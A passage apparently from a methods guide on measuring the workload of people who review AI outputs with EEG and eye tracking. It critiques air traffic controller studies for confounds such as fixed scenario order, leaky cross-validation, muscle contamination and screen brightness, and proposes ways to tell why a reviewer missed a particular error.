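The software then cut the recording into two-second windows, each starting 0.125 seconds after the one before. A two-second window can separate frequencies half a hertz apart, while a one-second window could separate them only to the nearest hertz. In a much longer window, though, the person's state might change partway through. The short step provides eight values a second, but neighbouring windows share 94% of their data. Five minutes of recording yields 2,385 windows, of which only 150 could fit without overlapping, so treating all 2,385 as independent observations would make the result seem far more certain than it is.

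Movement can also produce voltages that don't come from the brain. Di Flumeri and colleagues discarded any window in which the voltage exceeded ±100 microvolts, drifted steadily by more than 10 microvolts a second, or jumped by more than 25 microvolts between two readings. In a review test, the experimenter should report the share of windows discarded at each time limit. If hurried reviewers fidget more, the remaining windows will come from their calmer moments, and the index may understate their workload.

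The last step before computing the index is to set the frequency bands for each person. The controllers sat with their eyes closed for a minute, which makes alpha strong, and the software found the frequency where alpha peaked. Alpha was then defined as the band within 2 Hz of the peak, theta as 6 to 2 Hz below it, and beta, a faster rhythm, as 2 to 16 Hz above it. For someone with a peak at 9 Hz, this puts theta at 3 to 7 Hz and alpha at 7 to 11 Hz. The conventional bands would count this person's alpha between 7 and 8 Hz as theta. Because alpha falls as workload increases, this would cancel some of the rise in real theta.

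### Choosing features and adding them up

Each half-hertz step at each electrode gives one number per window, called a feature. The vigilance index drew on roughly 400 features, covering theta and beta at the front of the head, alpha over the central and parietal areas, and parietal theta. Aricò and colleagues had fewer to choose from because they used only nine electrodes, with frontal theta and parietal alpha.

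Both teams used stepwise linear discriminant analysis to decide which features to keep. The researcher first records the person in two known conditions, such as an easy task and a hard one, and labels the windows 0 and 1. The algorithm finds the feature that best predicts the labels and gives it a weight. It then keeps adding the feature that most improves the prediction, as long as that feature is statistically significant (p below 0.05). After each addition, it drops any earlier feature that no longer contributes (p above 0.1).

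The model may overfit by learning chance patterns in the calibration data that won't recur. Among 400 features unrelated to the labels, about 20 would pass a 0.05 test by chance. The patented version of the algorithm therefore tracks how much each new feature improves the model and stops adding them when the gain has become small and the number of features is still low.

The result is a weighted sum, which the software computes for every new window and then smooths:

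y(t) = w₁f₁(t) + w₂f₂(t) + … + wₙfₙ(t) + b

index(t) = average of y over the 30 seconds up to t

Here f₁ to fₙ are the selected features at time t, w₁ to wₙ are their weights, and b is a constant that puts the result on the right scale. Suppose the algorithm kept only two features, the frontal theta and parietal alpha from the table above, with weights of 0.2 and −0.1 and a constant of −0.2. The easy output then gives 0.2 × 6 − 0.1 × 10 − 0.2 = 0, and the hard one gives 0.2 × 9 − 0.1 × 6 − 0.2 = 1. The drowsy reviewer scores 0.1, almost the same as the alert reviewer with an easy output. A classifier (a program that sorts data into categories) can learn to distinguish only the categories labeled in its training data, and nobody was drowsy during this calibration.

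Aricò and colleagues also set a workload threshold for each student, averaging 0.48. Above it, workload counted as high and the system switched on extra automation. The threshold correctly classified 75% of windows in the calibration data, compared with 50% by chance. This accuracy may be optimistic because the training and testing windows came from the same two three-minute runs.

Smoothing is necessary because the value from a single two-second window jumps around too much to be useful. Aricò and colleagues chose a 30-second average with help from controllers and human factors specialists. A shorter average would have made the automation switch on and off too often, and a longer one would have reacted too slowly.

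Smoothing over thirty seconds is awkward for AI review, though, because the index takes 15 seconds to move halfway to its new level after a sudden jump in workload. If a reviewer has 30 seconds per output, the index at the start of each output describes the previous one. Experimenters who analyse the data after the session can avoid this by averaging the windows recorded during each output.

### When the labels follow the clock

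Calibration labels can contain errors that are easy to miss. For the vigilance index, each controller watched highly automated traffic for 15 minutes. Di Flumeri and colleagues labelled the first five minutes as high vigilance and the last five as low. This had some support from earlier research, which had found that vigilance declines after about ten minutes of monotonous work. They also told the controllers to expect two questions about the traffic, and asked both in the first five minutes to keep them alert early on.

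Nevertheless, every "high" window came from the start and every "low" window from the end. Much else changes over 15 minutes, as people settle into the chair, their posture slips and the contact between electrode and skin shifts. The algorithm picks whichever features best separate early windows from late ones, whether or not they reflect vigilance. An index that tracked only elapsed time would also decline over a later session, as a vigilance index should. Elapsed time alone would not explain why the index stayed higher in sessions where the system responded to low readings by giving controllers more to do, but that comparison can't show how much of the index reflects vigilance.

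Aricò and colleagues calibrated with separate easy and hard runs, which is better because the labels describe the task. But each student did only one run of each kind, so any other difference between the two runs could have influenced the weights.

### Near-perfect accuracy with three electrodes

Two studies from 2024 report much better results using gamma, the band above 30 Hz. In *Rapid Mental Workload Detection of Air Traffic Controllers with Three EEG Sensors*, Li, Zhu and Shao (2024) recorded 41 licensed controllers on a simulator. They compared 26 features and chose the sum of theta, alpha, beta and gamma power. They narrowed 59 electrodes down to three (CP2, CP3 and CP5), which lie between the central and parietal areas. With these three, the classifier was 100% accurate for 34 controllers and at least 98.6% accurate for the other seven.

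These figures are hard to interpret because every controller did the half-hour scenarios in the same order.

| Place in the session | Scenario | Aircraft | Workload label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rest | 0 | None |
| 2 | Heavy traffic with an object on the runway | 21 | High |
| 3 | Overload | 30 | High |
| 4 | Light traffic | 6 | Low |
| 5 | Heavy traffic | 21 | Medium |

A classifier given only the elapsed session time could get every label right. Li and colleagues also chose this order because a pilot experiment showed that it made the EEG data "most distinguishable". Choosing on that basis could easily favour an order in which the passage of time adds to the differences between scenarios.

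Assigning windows to the training and test sets at random could make matters worse, because almost every test window would then have close neighbours in the training set. The classifier can then succeed by recognising when a window was recorded instead of the workload. *k-Fold Cross-Validation Can Significantly Over-Estimate True Classification Accuracy* (White and Power, 2023) measured how large this effect can be. White and Power used EEG data from 15 people who had watched film clips a few minutes long, and trained a classifier to tell sad or otherwise negative clips from neutral ones. With a random split, it was right 90.9% of the time. They then made the labels meaningless by giving half the clips of each kind the wrong label. The accuracy was 92.1%, when it should have dropped to 50%.

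*The impact of cross-validation choices on pBCI classification metrics* (Schroeder, Fairclough and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem with workload, using data from 74 people doing memory tasks of varying difficulty. A linear classifier based on band power scored 73.3% when the researchers shuffled the windows before splitting them, but 62.5% when they trained it on the first block of each condition and tested it on later ones. For a more flexible method, the scores were 85.2% and 65.9%. A flexible classifier can learn more of the peculiarities of each block, so shuffling inflates its score more.

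Li and colleagues describe their validation inconsistently. They write that they split the data at random, but also that they held out each controller in turn, which would be cross-person validation (testing an index on people whose data were not used to build it). They acknowledge that nobody has yet verified the settings on other people. Even cross-person validation would not have solved the problem of the fixed order, because the held-out controller would have gone through the scenarios in the same order as everyone else. The index could still predict the labels from changes that most people share over time, such as growing drowsiness.

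The companion study, *Air Traffic Controller Workload Detection Based on EEG Signals*, by Shao, Li and Sun, used the same kind of fixed order with 16 controllers and split the data at random. It reports that a single electrode achieved over 95% of the accuracy of the full set. In absolute terms, accuracy with the best single electrode was 57.5% for four levels of workload. Two of the five half-hour recordings were labeled "high", so a classifier that always predicted "high" would score 40%.

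The ratios in that study did even worse. When Shao and colleagues used three levels, three of the five recordings shared a label, so always choosing that label would be 60% accurate. Theta to beta, alpha to beta and three other ratios were no more accurate than that. Classification of rest versus work was about 82% accurate with most of these ratios, but the controllers rested with their eyes closed. Closing the eyes raises alpha, so the classifier may only have detected whether their eyes were open.

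Shao and colleagues found that absolute powers generally beat ratios, and took this as a sign that absolute power reflects workload better. Another possible explanation is that the whole signal slowly grew or shrank during the session, which would change absolute power but not the ratios. With the scenarios in a fixed order, this drift would help a classifier tell them apart.

### Does gamma come from the brain or from muscles?

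Muscles in the jaw, forehead and neck produce electrical activity at about 20 to 300 Hz, which covers the whole gamma band. *High-frequency brain activity and muscle artifacts in MEG/EEG* (Muthukumaraswamy, 2013) reviews experiments in which researchers temporarily paralysed healthy volunteers to measure how much of this activity reaches the scalp. Even near the centre of the head, far from most of the muscles, paralysis reduced power about fivefold at 40 Hz and about tenfold at 80 Hz. The contamination increased when people did mental tasks, so measured gamma power could rise with workload even if the brain's own gamma activity stayed the same.

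Li and colleagues argue that their three electrodes, CP2, CP3 and CP5, avoid this problem. They cleaned the data with independent component analysis, which separates a recording into its likely sources so that researchers can remove the ones that look like muscle or eye activity. The cleaning barely changed the accuracy at these electrodes, and they concluded that there was little contamination to remove. But the accuracy would also stay the same if the cleaning had left the muscle activity in place. *Managing electromyogram contamination in scalp recordings* (Pope, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) tested this kind of cleaning on six people recorded before and during paralysis. The cleaning worked fairly well for beta but left gamma heavily contaminated.

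Muscle activity could therefore have contributed to the 2024 results. Controllers talk more on the radio when traffic is heavy, so jaw muscle activity might track workload quite well. An index based on it could be useful in a control room, but it probably wouldn't work for a reviewer who reads in silence. Reading can also contaminate the recording, because the muscles that move the eyes produce gamma too. According to *A Novel Method for Reducing the Effect of Tonic Muscle Activity*, tiny eye movements cause most of a gamma peak that researchers had often attributed to the brain's response to images.

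The fixed order of the scenarios could by itself explain accuracies near 100%, even if muscle activity played no part and gamma is not an unusually good measure of workload. Other studies also give gamma little support. It did not rise significantly in the study of pilots mentioned above, and *The impact of multisensory integration and perceptual load in virtual reality settings* notes that only a few workload studies have found significant effects outside theta and alpha. A convincing test would run the scenarios in a different order for each controller, measure accuracy on people left out of the training data, and check how much accuracy remains after removing everything above 30 Hz.

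For now, a test of AI review should leave out gamma. Frontal beta is also doubtful, because the forehead muscles are active from about 15 Hz upwards and people often frown when they concentrate. Pope and colleagues found that theta and alpha changed only slightly under paralysis, so the narrower set of features that Aricò and colleagues used is safer.

### Gel or dry electrodes

Gel electrodes use a conductive paste to connect the metal to the skin. They usually give a steadier signal than dry electrodes, but someone has to part the hair, apply the gel and check each contact, and the reviewer has to wash their hair afterwards. Dry electrodes press directly against the scalp. They are much quicker to put on, but the contact is usually poorer and more sensitive to movement.

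Aricò and colleagues used wet electrodes and Li and colleagues used paste, so their accuracies don't carry over to a dry headset. Gel is better for a first review test, where the aim is to find out whether the index works at all. An organisation that wants to use dry electrodes later should first have the same reviewers do matching blocks of work with each type. It can then compare how many windows are lost with each type and how clearly the index separates easy outputs from hard ones.

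Ten electrodes would cover the essentials: Fpz for blinks; F3, Fz and F4 for theta; P3, Pz and P4 for parietal alpha; and O1, Oz and O2 for occipital alpha.

### Stability from day to day

A workload index calibrated on one day may not work on another. The cap never sits in exactly the same place twice, and sleep and caffeine can change the EEG. Schroeder and colleagues analysed one data set in which 29 people did the same memory tasks on three days, a week apart. Accuracy estimates based on a single day were misleadingly high, on average 10.1% higher than estimates that spanned all three. Part of this gap is unrelated to the change of day, because within each day people did all the runs of one difficulty in a row, so a classifier could again learn the time instead of the workload.

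A reviewer should therefore do a calibration at the start of every session. One possible design has eight three-minute blocks, in which the reviewer checks easy (E) and hard (H) outputs in the order EHHE HEEH, so that difficulty doesn't correlate with elapsed time. The outputs should be of similar length and have no deadline, and the hard ones should be harder only because they require more comparisons with the source. Otherwise the index might reflect how fast the reviewer scrolls. The experimenter can train the classifier on the first four blocks and test it on the last four.

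Testing on separate blocks can also be too strict. In a second experiment, with 12 people, White and Power found that it often underestimated the true accuracy by 6 to 11 percentage points when the two conditions were hard to tell apart and each trial lasted a minute. A random split overestimated it by 8 to 12 points in most of the same comparisons. They recommend reporting both figures, along with the accuracy of a random split after swapping the labels of whole blocks. If this third figure is well above 50%, the classifier is recognising blocks, and the ordinary random-split accuracy can't be trusted.

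Daily calibration won't remove every difference between days, so time limits should be compared within a day. The four-session design with planted errors allows this because every session includes all four time limits. If a reviewer's index runs high one day because they slept badly, it will run high in both the untimed and hurried blocks, so the difference between them will be less affected.

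## Recording pupil size, blinks and eye movements

An eye tracker takes much less preparation than an EEG cap, and it records both where a reviewer looked and signs of how hard they were working. Its main weakness is that the display also affects the readings, and a brighter page or a wider column of text can change them more than a difficult output does.

### What each measure is and how workload changes it

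The eyes alternate between fixations and saccades, the fast jumps from one fixation to the next. People take in almost no visual information during a saccade, so they read during fixations. Gaze entropy measures how spread out or unpredictable the scanning is.

| Measure | Why workload might change it | Usual change under load | What else changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil diameter | Mental effort raises alertness, which acts on the muscles that widen and narrow the pupil | Larger | Brightness, gaze angle, blinks |
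| Blink rate | A blink interrupts vision, so people hold blinks back while taking in information | Lower | Fatigue, type of task |
| Blink duration | A shorter blink interrupts vision for less time | Shorter | Fatigue |
| Fixation duration | Difficult information takes longer to process | Longer | Fatigue, reading skill |
| Saccade length | People examine one area closely instead of scanning the whole display | Often shorter | Screen layout |
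| Gaze entropy | A complex task may require looking in more places, but pressure may also narrow attention | Disputed | Fatigue, screen layout |

To calculate gaze entropy, the experimenter divides the screen into areas and finds the share of fixations in each one, pᵢ. Pan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Tower Air Traffic Controller Multimodal Fatigue Detection*, used two versions:

stationary entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

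transition entropy = −Σ pᵢ Σ pᵢⱼ log₂ pᵢⱼ

Here pᵢⱼ is the probability that gaze leaving area i goes to area j. Someone who looks equally often at four areas has a stationary entropy of 2 bits. If 70% of the fixations fall in one area and 10% in each of the others, the entropy drops to about 1.4 bits. A reviewer who always alternates between an output and its source has a transition entropy of 0, because the next area is fully predictable. Pan and colleagues interpret low transition entropy as a sign that fatigue has made scanning stereotyped, but in AI review it could equally come from carefully comparing the output with its source.

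It is also unclear whether entropy rises or falls under load. Pan and colleagues cite a study of fighter pilots in which entropy rose with task complexity. Navia and colleagues cite one in which controllers' scanning narrowed from broad circles to lines as traffic grew, which would probably lower entropy. More generally, Aich and colleagues found that most controller studies report that an eye or heart measure predicted vigilance, but not whether the measure rose or fell.

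The most useful measure can depend on the task. In *REVELIO* (2025), pupil diameter distinguished high from low load with an AUC of 0.80 in a memory test but only 0.65 in driving, where eye movements reached 0.78. *Blink counts can differentiate between task type and load* (2017) proposes using blinks to tell apart kinds of task as well as levels of load. An experimenter therefore can't assume that the best measure for monitoring a radar screen is also the best for reviewing a contract.

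### Small effects in air traffic controllers

In an early study, *Subjective Workload Ratings and Eye Movement Activity Measures*, Ahlstrom and Friedman-Berg (2005) tested 11 experienced controllers in a realistic simulation of air traffic around storms and obtained usable eye data from six of them. They averaged the controllers' eye measures for each number of aircraft from two to nine. They also published the work as a journal article in 2006.

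With each added aircraft, the pupil was about 0.012 mm wider and blinks were about 4 milliseconds shorter. Saccades also became shorter, even though the average distance between aircraft increased with their number. Blink rate did not change significantly, whereas Navia and colleagues found a marked drop.

Going from two aircraft to nine would widen the pupil by less than 0.09 mm. Differences between people were much larger, with each controller's smallest recorded diameter ranging from about 2.4 to 3.9 mm. A pupil size of 3.5 mm therefore can't be used to judge workload without knowing what is normal for that person. The estimates per aircraft are also rough, because each comes from a line fitted to only eight averages.

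Ahlstrom and Friedman-Berg then tried to predict the number of aircraft in each minute from the eye measures and the distance to the storm. For single runs, the correlation between predicted and actual numbers ranged from 0.19 to 0.92. The top of that range is optimistic because they trained each neural network five times and kept the best result. When they averaged the data over all six controllers, the correlation was 0.58 with linear regression, which explained about a third of the variation, and 0.84 with a neural network. Averaging removes much of the noise that a system monitoring one person would have to handle.

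### What later classifiers have achieved

Recent classifiers seem to perform better, at least on people whose data they were trained on. Lemetti, Meyer and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Air Traffic Controller Workload from Eye-Tracking Data with Machine Learning*, recorded 18 licensed controllers, who rated their workload from 1 to 10 every three minutes. The best classifier had an F1 score of 0.87 for two levels of workload and 0.79 for three. F1 combines the share of cases that a classifier detects with the share of its detections that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. Without head-movement data, the scores were 0.83 and 0.75.

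However, few ratings exceeded 4, so Lemetti and colleagues counted ratings of 4 or more as high workload. The classifier mostly learned to recognise moderately busy controllers and may not recognise overloaded ones. The researchers also trained and tested it on shuffled periods from the same people, which can inflate the scores, as it does with EEG.

In two studies, fatigue classifiers did worse on new people. Pan and colleagues combined eye and heart data from 36 trainees and instructors, and accuracy fell from 83.5% to 59.4% when they tested the classifier on people left out of the training data. Even the higher figure is unimpressive, because 94% of the periods were labelled "alert" and always answering "alert" would have been more accurate. *Dual-Stream Fusion of Eye-Tracking and ECG Signals for Fatigue Detection* (Song, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reported accuracy of 85% on people in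 the training data and 71% on new people, but the share of fatigued periods detected fell from 83% to 23%. Workload classifiers may transfer to new people better than this, but a high score on people in the training data is no evidence that they do.

### Longer looking or harder thinking?

Some eye measures rise with difficulty only because difficult tasks take longer. Marchitto, Benedetto and colleagues (2016), in *Air traffic control*, asked 26 students to judge whether two aircraft at the same height would pass within 5 nautical miles of each other. The paths crossed at 90 or 135 degrees, and the closest distance between the aircraft was 0, 1, 6, 10 or 12 miles. Each student judged all ten combinations twice, for 20 trials. The researchers excluded the nine students who made more than six mistakes and analysed only the correct answers of the other 17.

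When two aircraft's paths crossed at 90 degrees, students took an average of 43 seconds and 165 fixations to recognise that the aircraft would collide. When the aircraft would pass 12 miles apart, the students took 19 seconds and 84 fixations. After the researchers controlled for response time, how far apart the aircraft would pass had no significant effect on the number or duration of fixations. Dividing the averages gives about 3.8 fixations a second for the collisions and 4.5 for the 12-mile trials, so the students did not move their eyes more often when the task was harder.

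The only effect that remained was in saccades longer than 15 degrees, which had a lower top speed in the conflict trials than in the others, mainly when the paths crossed at 90 degrees. Marchitto and colleagues had expected the slowest saccades at 6 miles, just outside the limit, but saccades there were faster than in the conflicts. Students also rated the 6-mile trials as less demanding than the conflicts, yet when the paths crossed at 90 degrees, they got 60% of the 6-mile trials wrong, compared with 20% of the conflicts. Neither the ratings nor saccade speed identified the trials in which people made the most mistakes.

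Reviewers under a time limit will make fewer fixations simply because they have less time, so the experimenter should report fixations per second and per 100 words as well as the total.

### Setting up the recording

Pupil experiments have no standard procedure. In *Methods in cognitive pupillometry*, Mathôt and Vilotijević (2022) note that methods vary even between experiments by the same research group. The experimenter should settle the data-processing rules before the test, as with the choice of EEG measure.

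**Sampling rate.** Sixty readings a second are enough to measure pupil size, count blinks and identify the areas people look at, but too few to measure saccade speed. Saccades in Marchitto and colleagues' study lasted about 45 milliseconds on average, so each would yield only two or three readings at that rate. Their tracker took 500 readings a second, or about 22 per saccade. Because readings at 60 a second are about 17 milliseconds apart, a small change in blink duration, such as 4 milliseconds, can be detected only by averaging over many blinks.

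**Calibration.** The reviewer looks at nine dots in turn so that the software can convert images of the eye into positions on the screen. Marchitto and colleagues also corrected for drift before every trial. In a longer review session, the experimenter can show a single dot between blocks and recalibrate if the recorded gaze is more than a degree from the dot.

**Lighting.** The room needs constant artificial light and no daylight. The screen should have a fixed brightness, with automatic dimming and night mode turned off. *Component processes in free-viewing visual search* used low-contrast grey displays that were almost identical on every trial. Reviewers need readable text, so dark grey letters on a light grey page are a reasonable compromise.

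**Personal baseline.** Before each block, the reviewer looks for ten seconds at a page of meaningless characters that is as bright as the outputs, to measure their resting pupil size at that time. *Online Multimodal Workload Assessment in Contact-Rich Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) expresses pupil size as (d − d₀)/σ₀, where d is the current diameter, d₀ the baseline and σ₀ a measure of the person's normal variation. Dividing by σ₀ helps compare people whose pupils vary by different amounts.

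The baseline must be free of blinks and lost data. Mathôt, Fabius and colleagues (2018) showed in *Safe and sensible preprocessing and baseline correction of pupil-size data* that either can distort everything calculated from the baseline. Suppose the true diameter is 3.5 mm, but a partly closed eyelid makes the tracker record 1.5 mm for a tenth of the baseline. The baseline average drops to 3.3 mm, and subtracting it makes every later reading 0.2 mm too large.

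**Areas of interest.** The output, the source document, the decision buttons and the clock should each have their own area of interest, with gaps between them. Lemetti and colleagues' tracker is accurate to about half a degree at best. On a screen 60 cm away, that is 5 mm, or roughly one line of ordinary text. Paragraph-sized areas are therefore safer than single words or lines, unless the text is large and widely spaced.

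**Lost data.** Trackers lose the eyes when people blink, look down or turn away. Pan and colleagues treated gaps of 75 to 500 milliseconds as blinks and filled them with a straight line between the readings on either side. Lemetti and colleagues discarded pupil sizes outside 2 to 8 mm, then filled all the gaps. Long gaps are better left empty, because a straight line across ten seconds is made-up data. As with discarded EEG windows, the experimenter should report the share of data lost at each time limit.

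In *The confounding effects of eye blinking on pupillometry, and their remedy*, Yoo, Ahn and Lee (2021) describe how the pupil narrows and then widens after each blink. Filling the gap in the recording therefore does not remove the whole effect of a blink. If reviewers blink less under time pressure, this alone can change their average pupil size. A simple check is to repeat the analysis without the few seconds after each blink.

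### Correcting for screen brightness

The effect of workload on the pupil is small. Navia and colleagues measured an average pupil size of 3.41 mm with six aircraft on the screen and 3.44 mm with twelve. A change in background brightness can easily have a larger effect. In the invented example below, a reviewer checks some outputs on a dark page and others on a white one.

| Pupil diameter in mm | Dark page | White page |
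|---|---|---|
| Looking at meaningless characters | 3.80 | 3.50 |
| Checking outputs without a time limit | 3.85 | 3.55 |
| Checking outputs under a tight deadline | 3.88 | 3.58 |

The deadline widens the pupil by 0.03 mm on both dark and white pages. If all the untimed outputs were on dark pages and all the hurried ones on white pages, the experimenter would compare 3.85 mm with 3.58 mm. They would conclude that time pressure shrank the pupil by 0.27 mm, which is nine times the size of the real effect and in the wrong direction.

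To correct this, the experimenter subtracts the baseline for the same kind of page. The untimed result becomes 3.85 − 3.80 = 0.05 mm and the hurried one 3.58 − 3.50 = 0.08 mm. This gives the correct difference of 0.03 mm.

Real outputs vary in brightness because some contain tables, pictures or more empty space. The experimenter can show each reviewer meaningless pages at five or six brightness levels, fit a curve, and subtract the diameter it predicts. Suppose that the dark page in the example has a brightness of 10 candelas per square metre and the white one 100. A curve through the two baselines is:

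expected diameter = 4.10 − 0.30 × log₁₀(brightness)

For an output with a brightness of 50, the expected diameter is 3.59 mm. If the tracker records 3.65 mm, the pupil is 0.06 mm wider than expected from brightness alone. The analysis should leave out the first few seconds after a page change, because the pupil is still adjusting.

By the same formula, a 26% difference in brightness between pages moves the pupil by 0.03 mm, as much as the deadline did. To keep the error below 0.01 mm, the difference has to be less than about 8%. The correction also assumes that effort widens the pupil by the same amount at every brightness, which may not hold when the pupil is very small. It is therefore best to use the same mix of pages at every time limit and correct only for the differences that remain.

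### What changes with text and code

When people scroll through an AI's output, an area marked at the top of the screen covers the first paragraph at one moment and the fifth at the next, so the software must record the scroll position and assign each fixation to the text that was there. The eyes also follow moving text smoothly, and a program that recognises only fixations and saccades will misclassify this movement. Splitting the output into fixed pages avoids both problems, but people should then practise with the pages, since many are used to scrolling.

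Line length changes the average size of saccades even if the text is equally hard. Suppose a reader moves forward in jumps of 2 degrees and returns to the start of the next line in one jump. A line spanning 10 degrees takes five forward jumps and a 10-degree return, which average 3.3 degrees. A line spanning 20 degrees takes ten forward jumps and a 20-degree return, which average 3.6 degrees. This 9% rise is about as large as the fall that Ahlstrom and Friedman-Berg's results imply for five or six extra aircraft. Only the wider layout produces saccades of more than 15 degrees, one on every line, so an experimenter who copied Marchitto and colleagues' measure of large saccades would mostly be measuring returns to the left margin.

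Longer lines can also distort pupil measurements. When the eye turns away from the camera, the tracker records a narrower pupil even if its real size is the same. *From pre-processing to advanced dynamic modeling of pupil data* describes a correction for horizontal eye movement during reading. Reviewers' eyes also move down the page, so it may be simpler to include both horizontal and vertical gaze positions in the statistical model.

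Rereading is harder to interpret. A reviewer may return to a sentence because it was confusing, because their attention wandered, or because they are checking a figure against the source. All three add fixations, but only the first necessarily reflects a harder text. Recording where the reviewer looked in between helps distinguish these causes. If they looked at the matching passage in the source before returning to the sentence, they were probably checking it.

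Skilled readers generally make shorter fixations and longer saccades than weaker readers, so someone working in a second language may look overloaded compared with a native speaker. Experience with a programming language has a similar effect when people read code. Code also has short, indented lines, and a reviewer may jump from where a function is used to where it is defined, so long saccades and high entropy can be part of competent checking. Many code editors have dark backgrounds, and a reviewer's pupils will change size substantially when they move between one and a white document.

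Researchers should keep the font, line width, background and zoom the same throughout, and analyse text and code separately. Before the test, each reviewer should read a few correct passages of both text and code in that layout, without a deadline. Each reviewer's fixations per 100 words and average saccade length on those passages are a better reference than the group average, because they reflect that person's reading habits.

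## Finding out why a particular error was missed

Pupil size averaged over a block of work may show that a reviewer was working hard, but it can't show why they approved a letter that gave the wrong dose. To find that out, the experimenter needs to know what the reviewer did with that error.

### Three kinds of miss

Suppose an AI-written letter gives a patient's dose as 50 mg, but the medical record says 5 mg, and a reviewer approves the letter. If the reviewer never looked at the dose, the error was *unviewed*. If they read it without realising it was wrong, the error was *unnoticed*. If they spotted the difference but wrongly decided it was fine, perhaps because they assumed a doctor had since raised the dose, the error was *misjudged*.

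More time or a clearer layout may help with errors the reviewer never looked at, but a reviewer who misjudges doses probably needs training. Li, Li and Lyu (2025), in *Tracking the Unseen and Unaware*, give similar advice about controllers who miss warnings. They recommend improving the display if controllers never look at a warning, reducing the workload if they look but don't take it in, and training them if they misread it.

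Li, Li and Lyu sort misses with a rule that combines gaze and response. The table's last column adds the equivalent for a review test.

| Gaze | Response | Their label | In AI review |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fixation on the warning | None | Ordinary blindness | Unviewed error |
| At least one fixation | None | Look but fail to see | Unnoticed error |
| At least one fixation | Wrong | Misinterpretation | Misjudged error |
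| At least one fixation | Right | Correct detection | Caught error |

The rule needs two changes before it works for AI review. First, the experimenter should let reviewers mark any passage they doubt, with a single click, before they decide, because reviewers press the same "approve" button whether they failed to notice an error or misjudged it. A reviewer who marks the wrong dose and then approves the letter misjudged the error, while one who reads the dose and doesn't mark it probably didn't notice the error.

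The other change is to define two areas of interest, one around the dose in the letter and one around the matching entry in the medical record, because nobody can recognise the wrong dose from the letter alone. A reviewer who read only the letter never saw the evidence, so it makes sense to count that error as unviewed. For an omission, the output contains nothing to look at, so the only area of interest is the source passage.

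### Which warnings students missed

Li, Li and Lyu tested their rule on 26 postgraduate students, who watched a 50-minute recording of simulated air traffic and counted the aircraft that entered, took off and landed. Meanwhile, 189 warnings appeared one at a time in a separate part of the screen. Each warning stayed for ten seconds, and the students had to record which of eight types it was. Before starting, they had learned the types and had to answer all 25 questions in a test correctly.

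The students missed 532 of 4,914 warnings, or about 11%. They never looked at 328 of these, more than half, looked at 109 without responding, and recorded the wrong type for 95. The proportions may be quite different in AI review, because a warning was on the screen for almost two-thirds of the session and always appeared in the same place, whereas an error in a text can be anywhere.

It was much harder to tell from gaze whether a student had noticed a warning they looked at. Neither the number of fixations nor their total duration differed significantly between unnoticed and correctly recorded warnings (p = 1.000 for both). Students looked at the unnoticed warnings later and made shorter saccades, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because Li, Li and Lyu analysed the full ten seconds for unnoticed warnings and only the time up to the response for correctly recorded ones. No gaze measure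 differed significantly between misread and correctly recorded warnings.

The results for pupil size are contradictory. Li, Li and Lyu conclude that students had larger pupils when they looked at a warning without noticing it, and attribute this to overload. However, the difference was significant only for the right eye, although both pupils normally widen together. Earlier in the paper, they also attribute the higher mental demand to correct detections instead. Causse, Imbert and colleagues (2016), in *The Role of Cognitive and Perceptual Loads in Inattentional Deafness*, found the opposite pattern with sounds. Their 20 students guided simulated aircraft while listening for alarm tones, and their pupils were smaller just before the tones they missed. Causse and colleagues interpret this as a brief lapse of attention. If overload widens the pupil and a lapse narrows it, pupil size alone can't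 identify a miss.

### Seeing without looking

The rule does not cover cases where someone answers a warning without looking at it, and such cases are common. In *Beyond the Gaze*, Li, Li and colleagues recorded 38 people with training in simulated air traffic control as they directed 17 aircraft for 40 minutes. Occasionally the label of another aircraft turned red for five seconds, and participants had to press a key within seven seconds of the label turning red.

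| | Pressed the key | Did not press | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked at the red label | 291 | 21 | 312 |
| Never looked at it | 57 | 52 | 109 |

People responded to more than half of the labels that, according to the eye tracker, they never looked at. Some of these may be tracking errors, because the tracker was accurate to between half a degree and one degree and could record a glance at the edge of a label as a glance beside it. A colour change is also easy to see in peripheral vision, outside the small area that people see sharply.

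Peripheral vision is less of a problem with text. A reviewer sees sharply across about 2 degrees, or 2 cm on a screen 60 cm away, and can't read a date far outside that area. They may be able to read a short word next to the one they are looking at, so each area of interest should extend about a centimetre beyond the error. Peripheral vision matters more for errors that change the look of the page, such as an empty field or a missing table.

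The opposite problem is that a single fixation counts as looking even if the gaze was only passing over the error on its way to another paragraph. The experimenter can require a minimum time, for instance half of what the reviewer normally needs for a passage of that length. Any minimum is somewhat arbitrary, so the experimenter should also report how many misses change category if the minimum is a third or two-thirds instead. If the tracker lost the eyes for much of the time the error was on screen, the experimenter should classify the miss as "unknown".

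A missing report also doesn't prove that someone failed to notice an error. A student who didn't record a warning may have noticed it but been too busy counting aircraft, and a hurried reviewer may see a small mistake and decide that it isn't worth a click. Navia and colleagues describe a study in which 13 controllers watched videos of their own eye movements and explained how they had made their decisions. Reviewers could explain their decisions in the same way after their last session, as long as the videos also include correct passages. Otherwise, reviewers could infer that every passage they were shown contained an error. Their explanations will still be partly guesswork, because people often can't remember why they passed over a sentence.

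Checking by hand whether someone looked at each error is slow. In a review test with fixed pages, software can do this by comparing the coordinates of each fixation with those of the error, so an AI model isn't needed. In *Beyond the Gaze*, GPT-4o judged whether the person had looked at the red label, using images of the screen with the gaze path drawn on top. It was right in 292 of 421 cases (69%), whereas always answering "yes" would have been right in 74%. Newer models may do better.

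### Skipped passages can look like leniency

Sorting misses by where the reviewer looked can change the conclusions drawn from the catch rate and false-alarm rate. In the earlier example, a tight deadline cut a reviewer's catch rate from 85% to 55% and their false-alarm rate from 10% to 5%, which suggested that they had mainly become more lenient.

Suppose instead that the hurried reviewer approves 35% of the material unread and judges the rest exactly as well as before. They catch 0.65 × 85% = 55% of the errors and raise false alarms on 0.65 × 10% = 6.5% of the correct outputs. This gives a sensitivity of about 1.65 and a criterion of about 0.69, close to the 1.77 and 0.76 in the example, although the reviewer's standards haven't changed.

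Gaze data can distinguish the two explanations. If the reviewer skipped passages, the misses might break down as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Missed errors | Unhurried | Hurried |
|---|---|---|
| Unviewed | 0 | 14 |
| Unnoticed | 3 | 2 |
| Misjudged | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 18 |

If the reviewer had become lenient, most of the additional misses would be errors that they had looked at, and perhaps marked, but misjudged. Telling a lenient reviewer to flag anything doubtful could help, but it wouldn't help a reviewer who skips passages, because they have no doubts about text they haven't read.

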